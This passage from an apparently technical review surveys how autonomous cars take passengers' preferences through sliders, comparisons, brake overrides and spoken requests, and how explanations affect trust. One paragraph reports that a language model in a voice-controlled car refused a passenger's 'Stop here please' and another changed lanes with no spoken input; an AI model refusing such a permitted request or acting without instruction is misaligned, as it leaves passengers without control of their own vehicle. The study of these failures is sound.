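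In a car, the ignored objective might be comfort or courtesy. A passenger in a hurry who sets comfort to zero means that a rough ride is acceptable, but under this rule the car would choose a rough ride over a smooth one that was just as quick and safe. A planner that discards options that aren't Pareto-optimal would avoid that extreme case, but it would keep both A and B.

Shaikh and Goodrich identified the flaw themselves in *A Measure to Match Robot Plans to Human Intent* (2020), in a setting where the enemies move. As the enemies retreat, the robot's path becomes stealthier than the person asked for, and the cosine similarity falls. Eventually the robot starts to replan, even though its path is better than when it set out. The flaw did not appear in the 2017 problems because they always offered paths across the whole range of trade-offs, so one of them was close to any mix of objectives.

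Their replacement, the intent threshold margin, treats each number in the intent as a minimum payoff. A path passes if it reaches every minimum. If no path passes, the software lowers the minimums in steps of 15 percent and ranks paths by how far the minimums must drop before they pass. An objective set to zero has no minimum, so extra stealth never counts against a path. In the example, however, A and B both pass before any lowering, so ranking A above B would require another rule, such as a weighted sum.

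To test the measure, Shaikh and Goodrich analysed how 47 people ranked four paths on each of nine maps. The average ranks correlated strongly with the new measure's (0.91). But cosine similarity put the paths in the same order on eight of the nine maps, so these results support both measures about equally. A test on maps where the two measures order the paths differently would show which one matches what people mean.

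### Whether people choose what they asked for

A control may record a person's stated preference accurately and still produce results they don't like, because people don't always choose what they say they want. *Comparing User Interfaces for Customizing Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska, 2024) tested this with film recommendations, where a person can accept or ignore each suggestion. The system balanced relevance to the person's taste, diversity within the list, and novelty, measured by how few people had rated a film.

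Each of 121 participants used one of four controls over six rounds:

- Linked sliders worked like those of the Adverb Palette.
- Shifted sliders looked the same, but the software silently raised the weight on relevance by about half.
- Relative options asked whether the next list should have less, slightly less, the same, slightly more or more of each quality than the last one.
- Plus and minus buttons let people distribute virtual coins among the three qualities, with four new coins each round.

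In each round, people saw a list that followed their settings next to one based on relevance alone, and clicked the films they would consider watching that night. They picked 2,200 films from the customised lists and 3,096 from the relevance-only lists. Even within the customised lists, the films they picked were more relevant, and less diverse and novel, than the films shown overall.

The control also influenced what people asked for, and a preference that depends on the control is a weak basis for deciding how close a car may pass a cyclist. People using the coins gave relevance an average weight of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for ordinary sliders and 0.53 for relative options. They then accepted 25 percent of the customised suggestions, compared with 31 to 32 percent for the other three controls. Dokoupil and colleagues found no difference in the starting weights that would explain this.

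A more charitable reading of the mismatch is that people may want variety in general but still prefer a familiar film tonight, or that the system's formula for novelty may not match what they mean by the word. Both could happen in a car. A passenger may choose a very cautious setting at home and resent it when late for a train, or may use "cautious" to mean gentle braking when the setting makes the car stop more often.

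The silent correction didn't solve the problem. People with shifted sliders rated the lists slightly higher, but the difference wasn't significant, and in the final questionnaire they agreed less that the films matched their interests. In a car, a hidden correction would also undermine explanations, because a comparison based on the corrected weight would contradict the setting on the passenger's screen.

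Relative options did best on understanding. Compared with ordinary sliders, they made the three qualities clearer to participants and the purpose of adjusting them easier to see, and Dokoupil and colleagues tentatively recommend them. They suit a passenger who has just crossed a junction and wants the next one to go differently. However, a step can be too small to change what the car does. In their study, the "more" option doubles a weight. If the car's weight on risk is 30, a request for more caution raises it to 60, but the car still edges forward at the example junction because it stops only above 62.5. A better control would move to the next setting that changes the car's behavior.

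### Driving-style screens in a simulator

Two studies with a simulator at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) let people adjust a car while it drove. In *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, Trende, Krefting and colleagues (2023) gave 11 participants a touchscreen with settings for following and overtaking on rural roads. A simple screen had three settings and a complex one had five. Both showed a sketch of an overtaking manoeuvre that changed with the settings, and the car's driving also changed immediately.

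All 11 participants started with a preset called "Relaxed" instead of "Defensive" or "Sport". Over a 15-minute ride, they changed each setting about four to six times, and made their last change to it after about six to nine minutes on average. Eight of the 11 had settled by the researchers' criterion. Ten preferred the complex screen, but everyone used it second, so practice may explain why they needed slightly fewer changes and less time with it.

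Their final choices don't fit on a line from cautious to fast:

| Setting | Defensive | Relaxed | Sport | Average final choice, complex screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap while following | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Gap when overtaking starts | 3.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Sideways acceleration setting | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Distance before moving back in | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m | 15 m |

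On average, participants wanted the car to pull out almost as early as in the defensive preset but to move sideways as briskly as in the sporty one, a combination that no preset offers. Trende and colleagues take the changes as a sign that the relaxed preset was not safe enough for the participants, but the brisker sideways movement and the shorter distance before moving back in are evidence against this. With only 11 participants, the averages may also describe a combination that nobody chose.

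In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), 14 people drove a simulated motorway route themselves, then used a similar screen to adjust how an automated car drove. With their chosen settings, the car drove more slowly and smoothly than they had, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. Shah and colleagues conclude that people want an automated car to drive more cautiously than they do themselves.

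That conclusion is plausible for speed and gaps, which people could influence. Lane position wasn't among the settings, so the more central position probably came from the automation itself, and some of the smoothness may have too. Shah and colleagues also report that people's choices were often inversely related to their own driving, based on negative cosine similarities. These could arise simply from measuring driving and choices against a shared average. Suppose one person drives with a gap of 1.4 seconds and chooses 2.0 for the car, while another drives with 1.6 and chooses 2.2. The person who keeps the larger gap also chooses the larger one. But both people drive below the overall average of 1.8 and choose above it, so measuring from that average gives each person a cosine of −1. Shah and colleagues don't specify whether they standardised the two conditions together, which would produce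 this effect.

On both screens, people adjust driving settings, such as seconds of gap and metres of distance, and have to work out for themselves how these affect the objectives. Adjusting by feel works better for comfort and time than for risk, because a passenger can notice a firmer swerve or a later arrival but not a small increase in the chance of a collision.

### Asking for a change, or showing one

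Other controls let a person react to a proposed solution without setting a whole mix. *ParetoChat* (Ceyhan, 2026) reviews several from interactive optimisation. With aspiration levels, the person sets a target for each objective, such as a delay of at most 8 seconds and a risk of at most 10 percent. Targets are often easier to interpret than weights. With the NIMBUS method, the person sorts the objectives into those that should improve, improve up to a target or stay the same, and those that may get worse or change freely. The last category lets the person directly express the indifference that cosine matching gets wrong.

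ParetoChat uses a large language model to turn ordinary sentences into settings for an existing optimiser. It then presents the solution, explains how it translated the request and asks for feedback. Ceyhan, who works at the delivery company Just Eat Takeaway, compared it with older interactive methods, using a second language model to simulate the user. ParetoChat needed fewer candidate solutions, but their quality was less consistent. When Ceyhan applied it to past assignments of orders to couriers, it sometimes mistranslated preferences, so he argues for showing users the resulting settings and letting them make corrections.

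A passenger who tells a car to "be a bit less timid around bikes" could mean a lower weight on risk, a larger slack, or a change that applies only to distant cyclists. If the car replied "I will accept up to 10 percent risk to cross sooner," the passenger could object before the next cyclist appears.

People can also show a preference by correcting one detail. *Preference-Guided Multi-Objective UI Adaptation* (Song, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes software that arranges windows around a user of a mixed-reality headset. When the user moves one window, the software checks which objectives the move affected, ranks the objectives in priority levels and searches for a Pareto-optimal layout close to the correction. In a test with 12 people, users made significantly fewer manual adjustments than with two other methods, but their ratings of the overall experience did not differ significantly.

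A similar control in a car might let a passenger drag the planned stopping point on a map farther back from the cyclist's path. From the added clearance, and perhaps a longer delay, the software would infer that clearance matters more to the passenger. That could be wrong, since the passenger may have moved the point to avoid stopping in a puddle. The consequences would also be much larger than those of correcting one window in a headset, because the car would apply the new priority order at every junction.

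### Previewing consequences

The controls differ in how many objectives they can handle, what a person sees before committing to a choice, and how long they take to use.

| Control | Objectives | Preview | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour palette | Three tested, and more colours may be confusing | The matching path, after each new blend | About the same as sliders |
| Linked sliders | Three tested, more possible | The matching path, while the slider moves | Short |
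| Triangle | Three only | The path for the mouse position | Longer than palette or sliders |
| Waypoints | Three tested | The drawn path and its scores | Longest of these four |
| Relative options | Three tested | None until the next list | Not timed separately |
| Driving-style screen | Up to five driving settings, no objectives | A sketch, then the ride itself | Six to nine minutes until the last change |
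| Correcting one detail | Several, in priority levels | The new layout | Fewer adjustments than by hand |
| Conversation | Any that the optimiser scores | A proposed solution with its values | At least one exchange per solution |

The Adverb Palette can show exactly what a choice will do, because the person is choosing one path on one map. A passenger's setting also applies at junctions the car hasn't reached yet, so any preview can show only a sample of its effects. At a single junction, the car could divide the slider into zones labelled stop, edge and go. With weights from 0 to 100, the edge zone would take up more than half of the slider, and the passenger would see that most movements within it change nothing.

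For a setting that applies to many junctions, the car could replay recent crossings under the new setting so that the passenger can judge its total effect, which a slider position doesn't show. For example, the replay might show that the car would have stopped at three of the last ten junctions where it edged forward, and that the ride would have taken 15 seconds longer.

Replays show risk poorly because, at realistic risk levels, the passenger would almost never see a conflict in them. The interface therefore has to show risk as a number next to the replay, or the riskier setting will just look faster. The replay also depends on the planner's model of how a cyclist would have reacted to a car that behaved differently.

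People may also judge a preview differently from the ride it represents. Participants in *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025) first customised a robot's signals, then relied on them while doing a word puzzle. A passenger who approves a setting on a parked car's screen could likewise try it on a short ride, while reading or talking, before saving it.

A preview can go out of date during the trip. In *When does a Human Replan?*, Shaikh and Goodrich (2018) studied paths that drift away from a person's intent as the environment changes. They later extended their interface so that certain events prompt the person to consider a new plan. A remote operator watching a stationary car could respond to such a prompt, but a passenger has only seconds at a junction, so the car would have to act on the old setting and prompt the passenger afterwards.

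## Turning preferences into driving behaviour

A passenger can move a slider, choose between two drives, press the brake or tell the car to hurry. Software then has to turn that input into changes in steering, throttle and braking. It can do this in four ways, each with its own typical failure.

| Input from the person | What the software updates | What changes on the road | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
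| Weights, set while the car drives | Nothing in the trained policy, which takes the weights as an extra input | The next steering and throttle commands | The name of an objective doesn't match the driving it produces |
| Choices between drives or policies | An estimate of the weights, or limits on the search for a better policy | Driving after the next round of planning or training | The search gets stuck, or the answers contradict each other |
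| Overrides | Marks for actions under the risk or comfort objective | Later choices in similar scenes | The software misreads why the person intervened |
| Spoken requests | Controller settings, or the choice of a manoeuvre | Speed, smoothness and sometimes the lane | A late answer, a refusal or the wrong manoeuvre |

### Weights as an input to the policy

A preference-conditioned policy, a = π(s, w), chooses an action a based on the state s and a list of weights w that represents the desired trade-off. Engineers train it with many sets of weights, so one network can drive gently or briskly without further training. A planner that must re-solve its model after every change can take minutes, whereas this policy uses the new weights in its next action.

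*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* describes such a policy, which Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz trained at the University of Bonn. It has four adjustable objectives:

- Aggressiveness rewards strong acceleration and fast turning.
- Comfort penalises jerk and abrupt changes in speed, steering and throttle.
- Speed rewards driving close to a target based on the speed limit.
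- Efficiency rewards light throttle and gentle acceleration, as a rough stand-in for saving fuel.

A fifth reward, for basic driving skill, stays fixed. It covers collisions, leaving the road, lane keeping and progress along the route, so a passenger cannot directly choose more risk to save time. But these penalties only discourage collisions, and a passenger's weights could still affect how often they happen.

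The policy receives a camera image with every pixel labelled by type, such as road or vehicle, along with the car's motion, the speed limit, the next waypoint and its last three control inputs. It sets the steering and the throttle or brake ten times a second. Training took a million learning steps on random routes in four towns of the CARLA simulator, with new random weights for each drive. It also replayed past experience under different weights, so the policy could learn something about speed from a drive recorded with a high weight on comfort. Training added a penalty when the predicted values of the objectives pointed in a different direction from the weights, similar to the cosine matching in the Adverb Palette.

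Changing the weights changed how the car drove. On a right turn at a T-junction, it reached 4.1 m/s with all the weight on speed and averaged about 2 m/s with all the weight on comfort. Its sideways acceleration was 0.9 m/s² with the comfort setting and peaked at 4.2 m/s² with the aggressive one. Over 480 drives, more weight on comfort lowered speed and jerk, and more weight on aggressiveness raised acceleration and jerk.

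The name "aggressiveness" is misleading for a passenger who is late, because the objective rewards hard acceleration and sharp turning rather than early arrival. On the T-junction turn, the aggressive car lost speed in the bend, so the passenger could have a rough ride without saving any time.

The driving was also poor. Surmann and colleagues tested ten separately trained versions on seven routes of 300 to 800 metres, with 540 sets of weights each. On average, the cars completed 57 percent of a route and scored 42 out of 100 on a CARLA measure that lowers the route completion score for collisions and other infractions. They also ignored traffic lights, which the researchers had left out of the task. The experiment shows that one network can change its driving style on request, but not that any of the styles is safe. The collision rates are averaged over all the weights, so they don't show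 whether the aggressive settings caused more crashes than the comfortable ones. An interface would need collision rates for individual settings to warn passengers about them.

### Inferring a preference from comparisons

Someone who can't name a weight may still be able to say which of two drives they liked better. At the example junction, a passenger who prefers edging to both stopping and going has a weight on risk between 9.375 and 62.5, assuming that a weighted sum describes their preference. The software can then narrow this range by asking the passenger to choose between, for example, a 10-second wait with no risk and a 4-second crossing with a risk of 0.2. These options score equally at a weight of 30, so a passenger who chooses to wait has a weight between 30 and 62.5.

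People sometimes give inconsistent answers, so ruling out every weight that conflicts with an answer could permanently exclude the right one. It is safer to assign a probability to each possible weight and update the probabilities after each answer, which limits the effect of a single mistake.

*Learning a Policy from User Preferences* (Zeng, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, presents a method that uses a person's choices to narrow the search for better policies, without inferring weights. The thesis cites another method, by Roijers and co-workers, that learns weights from pairwise questions.

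The software first trains several policies with evenly spread weights and shows the user the ones that are Pareto-optimal among those found so far. The user picks a favourite. For each objective, the favourite's average reward z then sets a lower limit for the next round,

ℓ(z) = z − δ√|z|

where δ controls how much worse than the favourite a policy may be. The software continues training only from policies that meet every limit, and the user chooses again. Over several rounds, the limits close in on the kind of policy the user likes. Users who change their minds can return to an older policy outside the limits.

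The square root makes this margin depend on the units. Suppose the favourite has a risk of 0.08 and a delay of 7 seconds, both counted as negative rewards, and δ is 0.5 (an invented value). The limits are then 0.22 for risk and 8.3 seconds for delay. If an engineer records the same risk as 8 percentage points, its limit becomes 9.4 points, so the permitted risk falls by more than half although the user's preference hasn't changed. A car that used this method would need a separate margin for each objective.

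Zeng compared the method with a version that asked the user nothing, using two standard test problems and a simulated user who always picked the policy closest to a target. In one problem, a car has to climb out of a valley while saving time and fuel. When the target favoured time, the interactive method succeeded in all five runs, after an average of 2.9 million training steps, while the other version did not succeed in any of its five runs within 5 million steps. When the target was balanced, both succeeded, but the interactive method was slower.

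The other problem involved a simulated running robot, and the questions often made the results worse. The interactive method missed the balanced target in two of five runs, while the version without questions never missed it. The interactive method missed the speed target in four runs and the other version missed it in one. The interactive method did better only with a target that favoured low effort. Zeng suggests that the limits left too few other policies to explore, so the search got stuck while the simulated user kept choosing the same policy. A real person might notice the lack of progress and choose differently, or might get tired of being asked.

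Average running times ranged from 11 minutes to well over an hour, even for these simple problems. The method is therefore better suited to engineers preparing driving profiles than to passengers who want to change how the car handles the next junction.

### The driving style people think is their own

A car that copied the way its passenger drives would not need to ask about their preferences. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) used a driving simulator to test whether people want a car that drives as they do. Participants tended to prefer a car that drove significantly more defensively than they did. They preferred the style they thought was their own, but their actual driving was more aggressive than they thought. Their preferences also depended on the driving scenario.

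Someone who asks the car to "drive like me" may therefore be accurately describing what they want, but a car that copied recordings of their driving would be too aggressive for them. Asking people to compare drives they have just experienced avoids this problem, because their answers don't depend on how well they know their own habits.

In a partial replication by Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), participants also set the automated car to drive more cautiously than they had driven themselves. Both studies used simulators, where participants couldn't be injured or arrive late for work, so the results are probably better evidence of what people find comfortable than of how much risk they would accept to save time.

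### Learning from the brake pedal

A car can learn from a person's overrides without asking them questions. *Learning safety and human-centered constraints in autonomous vehicles*, Nissan's patent US 11613269, describes a car waiting at a stop line as a pedestrian approaches. The car enters the intersection, and the person inside brakes abruptly. The software compares the override with what the car would normally do. If the difference in braking or steering exceeds a threshold, the software updates the risk objective. A milder correction updates the preference objective, which covers factors such as passenger comfort. In this example, the mark for entering the intersection changes from +1 to −1 under the risk objective.

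The software can also learn when nobody intervenes. If it predicted an override that didn't happen, it may set the mark to +1. This treats the lack of an override as approval, even though the passenger may have been asleep or had no brake pedal.

The threshold measures how abruptly the person braked, which does not reliably indicate why, and the procedure has no step for finding out. The software counts hard braking for a pothole or a missed turn as evidence that going near pedestrians is risky. When an attentive driver sees a pedestrian early and brakes gently, it classifies this safety correction as a matter of comfort, so the car may learn the least about risk from the best drivers.

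The damage from one misread override depends on how the software combines it with earlier data. If a single override sets the mark for going at −1, a slack of 0.1 on risk rules out going in that situation from then on, and the car can't learn that going was safe unless it takes an exploratory action. Averaging over many crossings would reduce the effect of each override, but a misread one could still change the car's behaviour. Suppose a person overrides the car in 3 of 20 crossings, twice for pedestrians and once for a pothole. The car would estimate the risk at 0.15 and stop going. Without the pothole override, the estimate would be 0.10, which the slack just allows.

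Underestimating risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. In the patent, the software can lower the risk value when a high-risk action has a high success rate. But an action with a 1 percent chance of causing a conflict on each attempt has about a 60 percent chance of causing none in 50 attempts, so even a long run of successes is weak evidence that it is safe.

The patent's claims also cover data combined from a region, a company or a whole fleet. Combining data would dilute one driver's odd habits, but it wouldn't remove the effect of a pothole that makes every driver brake at the same junction. It could also give a nervous passenger marks learned from bolder passengers.

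As a simple safeguard, the car could check its sensor records for a road user whose path crossed its own, and leave the risk objective unchanged if there was none. Sensors can miss things a driver sees, so the car could also ask about the override after the ride. The patent already includes a touchscreen questionnaire, and one more question ("Did you brake for the pedestrian?") would take seconds to answer.

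*Learning from Mistakes* (2026) avoids guessing why a takeover happened by defining the possible reasons in advance. It describes further training for a vision-language-action model in which an expert takes over only when one of three conditions occurs, relating to following, collision and restarting. The software records the expert's driving with a text label derived from the expert's internal logic. However, the model learns only from the kinds of failure that engineers thought of, so it would not learn that a particular passenger hates edging towards cyclists.

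The same method collects data from the moments before each takeover, because a good correction often has to start before the braking. An ordinary override can also come too late. In the patent's scene, the person braked only after the mistaken decision to enter the intersection.

### Spoken requests

People can also tell the car what they want. *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Talk2Drive, an early system that did this on a real car. Speech recognition software turns a request such as "Could you drive more conservatively?" into text. GPT-4, a language model running on a remote server, receives the text with a description of the weather, the traffic, the speed limit and earlier requests. It then writes a short program that sets the car's target speed and how far ahead the steering controller looks along the path.

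The car rejects a program with an invalid format or unsafe values, such as a target speed above the limit. After the trip, the person can give feedback, which the system stores with the request and the program. If someone who was driven to urgent care comments that the car was a little too fast, the model can set a slightly lower speed next time.

Talk2Drive reduced the rate at which drivers took over by 75.9 percent, and its memory of past trips reduced it by up to a further 65.2 percent. *LLM4AD* (2024), a later account of the project, reports reductions of 56.3 to 100 percent, depending on the driving scenario. Ordinary traffic would bring more surprises than these tests did, since most of them took place on a proving ground that used to be an airport runway, and the parking tests took place in a stadium car park (Purdue University, *Autonomous vehicles could understand their passengers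 better with ChatGPT, research shows*).

Takeovers are also an ambiguous measure of personalisation. A driver who can ask the car to slow down has less reason to brake, so takeovers may become rarer even if the car's initial estimate of the driver's preferences is no more accurate than before.

A later system by the same group puts a smaller model inside the car, which avoids the three or four seconds that a remote model can take to respond. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control*, report up to 76.9 percent fewer takeovers with it on a real Lexus. The model uses a camera image and the spoken request to choose six numbers, three for the steering controller and three for the speed controller. The speed controller computes the acceleration as

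α = K<sub>p</sub> e + K<sub>i</sub> Σ e Δt + K<sub>d</sub> Δe/Δt

where e is the difference between the desired and the current speed, and the three K values come from the model. Suppose the car is 2 metres per second too slow. Ignoring the other two terms, raising K<sub>p</sub> from 0.5 to 1 doubles the acceleration from 1 to 2 m/s².

The car then reaches its desired speed sooner, but the six numbers don't include that speed, and a separate module plans the path. A passenger who says "I'm in a hurry" therefore gets brisker driving, but the system doesn't change the car's choice between stopping, edging forward and going at a junction, or the trade-off behind it.

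Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, looked for failures in Talk2Drive's published software. They spoke 30 commands to each of four language models, which had to choose a driving script. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" by saying it could not assist. When asked to slow down and move to the right lane, GPT-5.2 only adjusted the speed, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose a lane change to the left even though the speech recogniser had produced no text from the request.

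Three of the models averaged between 1.8 and 3.7 seconds from speech to action. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car covers about 50 metres in 3.7 seconds. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which works through reasoning steps before it answers, averaged 17.5 seconds for the language stage alone and once took 105 seconds in total.

The models' choices matched a simple keyword rule in 57 to 70 percent of cases, but this doesn't measure accuracy. For example, the rule responds to "Please speed up" with a lane change to the left, and all four models did the same. Feakins and colleagues present their results as proof that such failures occur, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

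A delay of three seconds makes a spoken "stop" unreliable but hardly matters for a lasting preference, such as a larger gap to the car ahead. A button or a fixed voice command could therefore trigger an immediate stop without a language model, while the model handles preferences and reads its interpretation back before the car applies it. *LLM4AD* points out that Talk2Drive keeps the slow language model separate from real-time control. This lets the car keep driving safely while it waits for an answer, but a passenger still needs another way to stop the car if the model refuses.

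### Learning which trade-offs are attainable

Any of these methods can produce a request that the car can't fulfil, such as a ride that is safer, faster and smoother at once. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (Elayan and Kontar, 2026) uses recorded traffic to estimate what is possible. The data come from automated cars at four intersections and on half a kilometre of freeway in Washington, DC.

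They score each recorded moment from 0 to 1 on safety, efficiency and what they call interaction. The safety score comes from a statistical model of collision risk. The efficiency score is higher when the car keeps a short gap to the vehicle ahead and passes less of its speed changes on to the vehicle behind. The interaction score is higher when jerk is low and braking is gentle, so it is closer to passenger comfort than to courtesy. They then find the Pareto-optimal moments and fit a smooth surface through them.

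An interface could use such a surface to limit the settings it offers. If a passenger asks for a certain level of safety and smoothness, the surface gives an estimate, based on the data, of the highest efficiency achievable with both, and the software can grey out the part of the slider beyond it. The distance from a moment of driving to the surface also shows how much the driving could improve. The median distance was 0.45 for interaction, 0.19 for safety and 0.15 for efficiency, so the cars had the most room to become smoother.

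Only 43 moments, or 0.23 percent, were Pareto-optimal. This low share is weak evidence about how well the cars drove, though Elayan and Kontar take it as confirmation that cars rarely do well on all three objectives at once. The percentage implies a total of about 18,700 moments, and about 55 of those would be Pareto-optimal if the three scores were independent random numbers.

A bigger problem for an interface is that the car could not choose between the recorded moments. A car following steadily in light traffic can beat a car braking for a cyclist on all three scores because its situation is easier. A surface built from all the moments together will show the passenger better scores than the car can achieve at a difficult junction.

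Separate surfaces for similar scenes would fix this, but they need far more data. The intersection recordings contain only left turns, and the freeway cars stayed mostly in one lane. For a car waiting behind a cyclist, the planner's estimates for stopping, edging and going are a better guide to the available trade-offs. Recorded traffic can help engineers check whether those estimates are realistic.

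## What explanations do for passengers and drivers

An explanation can help someone understand a car's choices, trust the car, feel comfortable in it, or decide when to intervene. Understanding means being able to predict or judge what the car does, and trust means being willing to rely on it. Comfort includes feeling safe and free of anxiety. People intervene correctly if they override the car when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right. Experiments usually measure only one or two of these effects, mostly with questionnaires.

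A display can improve one effect on drivers while worsening another. *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (Colley, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier studies of displays that showed how uncertain the automation was. Beller and co-workers found that a simple symbol increased trust. Helldin and co-workers found that abstract bars reduced trust but led drivers to take control sooner. If the automation is unreliable, less trust and an earlier takeover may be what the driver needs, but a study that measured only trust would have counted the bars as a failure.

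The delivery-robot experiment with contrastive explanations showed people trade-offs and measured their understanding. In experiments with cars, the explanations have mostly covered only what the car is doing and what caused it, so these experiments provide only indirect evidence about explaining trade-offs.

### "How" and "why" messages

Many studies divide a car's messages into two types. "How" messages describe the action, such as "The car is stopping", and "why" messages give its cause, such as "Obstacle ahead". In *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Avgousti reports from earlier research that "why" messages alone produced the most trust, while the two types together improved safety the most. But the combination can take more mental effort to follow, and it leaves out the option that the car rejected.

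Drivers have less attention to spare than passengers. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, review research on the timing of explanations, including a 2015 study by Koo and co-workers. They conclude from it that constant explanations can overload drivers of semi-autonomous cars and distract them from their main duties. They suggest alerting drivers only at certain moments, such as when the car asks them to take over, when a sensor fails or when driving conditions change substantially.

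Two other studies in the same review examined when people want an explanation. Haspiel and co-workers found that drivers prefer to hear it just before the car acts rather than afterwards. Kim and co-workers tested passengers on a real road, with an experimenter secretly playing the part of the automation. The passengers wanted explanations in critical and risky situations but not all the time. These results concern preferences and don't show that people who hear an explanation early understand it better or intervene more wisely. For a trade-off, the car could announce the stop and its cause beforehand and give the comparison only if the passenger asks.

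### Vague explanations and wrong ones

The more detail an explanation contains, the easier it is for a passenger to notice that the car has misread the scene. In *A transparency paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) tested whether passengers feel better if the car hides its harmless mistakes. At the University of Oxford, 39 people wore a virtual-reality headset and took three rides through a simulated city, each lasting four to five and a half minutes. The car announced other road users and gave spoken reasons for its actions, such as "Stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane", but did not mention trade-offs.

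On one ride, the explanations were too vague to reveal a mistake. They described pedestrians as "road users", everything from bicycles to vans as a "vehicle", and a traffic light as a "traffic sign", without giving its colour. The explanations were specific on the other two rides. On one of these, 1 of 22 explanations was wrong because the car misidentified another car as a van. On the other, 12 of 24 were wrong. For example, the car misidentified a pedestrian as a cyclist, or reported that a green light was switched off. The mistakes never affected the driving, which was correct on all three rides.

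During each ride, participants pressed a button whenever the car's decision or explanation made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. Afterwards, they rated how safe and how anxious they had felt and how much they had wanted to take over.

| Average result | Vague | Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | Specific, 12 of 24 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (1 to 7) | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety (1 to 7) | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
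| Wish to take over (1 to 7) | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per ride | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Vague explanations that hid the mistakes brought no measurable gain in comfort over specific explanations with one error. The ratings differ by only 0.04 points for safety and 0.02 for anxiety, so they don't support Omeiza and colleagues' conclusion that passengers prefer specific explanations when the car's perception is nearly perfect. Participants pressed the button more often on the vague ride, which seems to favour specific explanations, but that ride was also the longest. Per minute, they pressed it about 0.41 times on the vague ride and 0.38 times on the specific ride with one error.

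Frequent errors lowered perceived safety and raised anxiety by about 1.1 points each, or roughly 0.8 standard deviations, compared with the other specific ride. In written comments, 25 of the 39 participants called the explanations implausible. One of them had wanted to look at the buildings but kept watching the road to check that the car was making the right decision. Wrong explanations can therefore take away one of the main benefits of an autonomous car, not having to pay attention to the road.

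Passengers' wish to take over is harder to interpret. It was significantly stronger with many errors than with vague explanations, but it did not differ significantly between the two rides with specific explanations. Omeiza and colleagues suggest that passengers may tolerate errors they know about without wanting control. However, the average rose by 0.56 points between those two rides, an effect that a sample of 39 can easily miss. Seven people also mentioned taking over in their comments after the ride with many errors, compared with two after each of the others. Passengers had no way to take over, so the study can't show whether they would have intervened correctly. Any takeover would have been a mistake, because the car always drove correctly.

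Each type of explanation was tested on a different route. The routes were in the same town and had similar events, but the roads may account for some of the differences in results. A deployed car is also likely to get far fewer than half of its explanations wrong, and the experiment tested no error rates between 5 and 50 percent.

An explanation of a trade-off can go wrong in more ways, because it states what the car saw, which option it rejected, how much time that option would have saved and how much risk it would have added. If each of these four statements were wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 19 percent of explanations would contain an error. Passengers can see whether the car has mistaken a pedestrian for a cyclist, but they can't check the risk figure. The errors that made participants in Oxford anxious were easy to notice, but a wrong risk figure could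 go unnoticed and mislead passengers about which setting to choose.

Errors can also start with the passenger's question. Atakishiyev and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, about five recorded traffic scenes. It seemed to answer ordinary questions correctly but failed on questions with a false premise, such as why the car was turning left when it was actually turning right. A passenger could easily ask such a question about a trade-off, for instance why the car risked going when it had only edged forward. The interface should correct the premise before it compares the options, or the passenger may adjust a setting to prevent something that never happened.

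### Speech, text and two buttons

Avgousti compared spoken with written explanations in a simulated driverless car. The 36 participants each took three rides in virtual reality. The first ride had no explanations or controls, the second added two buttons, and the third added explanations, which 18 people heard and 18 read on a display. Every message gave an action and its cause, such as "The car is stopping. Obstacle ahead", and none mentioned an alternative.

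After the third ride, people who had heard the explanations rated their trust 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale than people who had read them (95 percent interval −0.42 to 0.88), and pressed the buttons 1.06 more times on average (−2.06 to 4.17). Neither difference was significant, and the intervals are too wide to conclude that speech and text work equally well. With 18 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of nearly a full standard deviation or more.

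The choice between speech and text may depend more on what the person is doing. Speech lets a supervising driver keep watching the road, while text lets a passenger read at their own pace. In a study summarised by Atakishiyev and colleagues, Schneider and co-workers compared light, sound, text, vibration and object highlighting. Participants were dissatisfied with text and sound, and found sound disturbing in the long run, an annoyance that a single simulator ride is too short to reveal.

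The two buttons in the Delft study let people influence the car for seven seconds at a time. "Inform" made it slow down, or creep forward if it was standing still. "Intervene" reversed its decision, so a stopping car drove on and a moving car stopped. The 17 people who spoke well of the buttons gave the car an average trust score of 5.03, compared with 4.35 from the other 19. Avgousti concludes that the buttons significantly increased trust among people who liked them.

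The experiment can't support that conclusion because everyone had the buttons on the third ride and Avgousti measured trust in the car only after that ride, so there is no trust score from a ride without buttons for comparison. People who already trusted the car may also have liked its buttons. Those who had said before the experiment that they were more comfortable with automation tended to give higher trust scores afterwards (a correlation of 0.48).

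Participants also ranked the three rides by comfort. Thirty-two of the 36 found the ride with both buttons and explanations the least uncomfortable, but they always took it last, when they were most used to the simulator. Twelve people preferred the ride with neither buttons nor explanations to the one with buttons alone. Avgousti had told them to press the buttons often on that second ride for practice, and pressing too often could cause a minor collision, which may have put some of them off.

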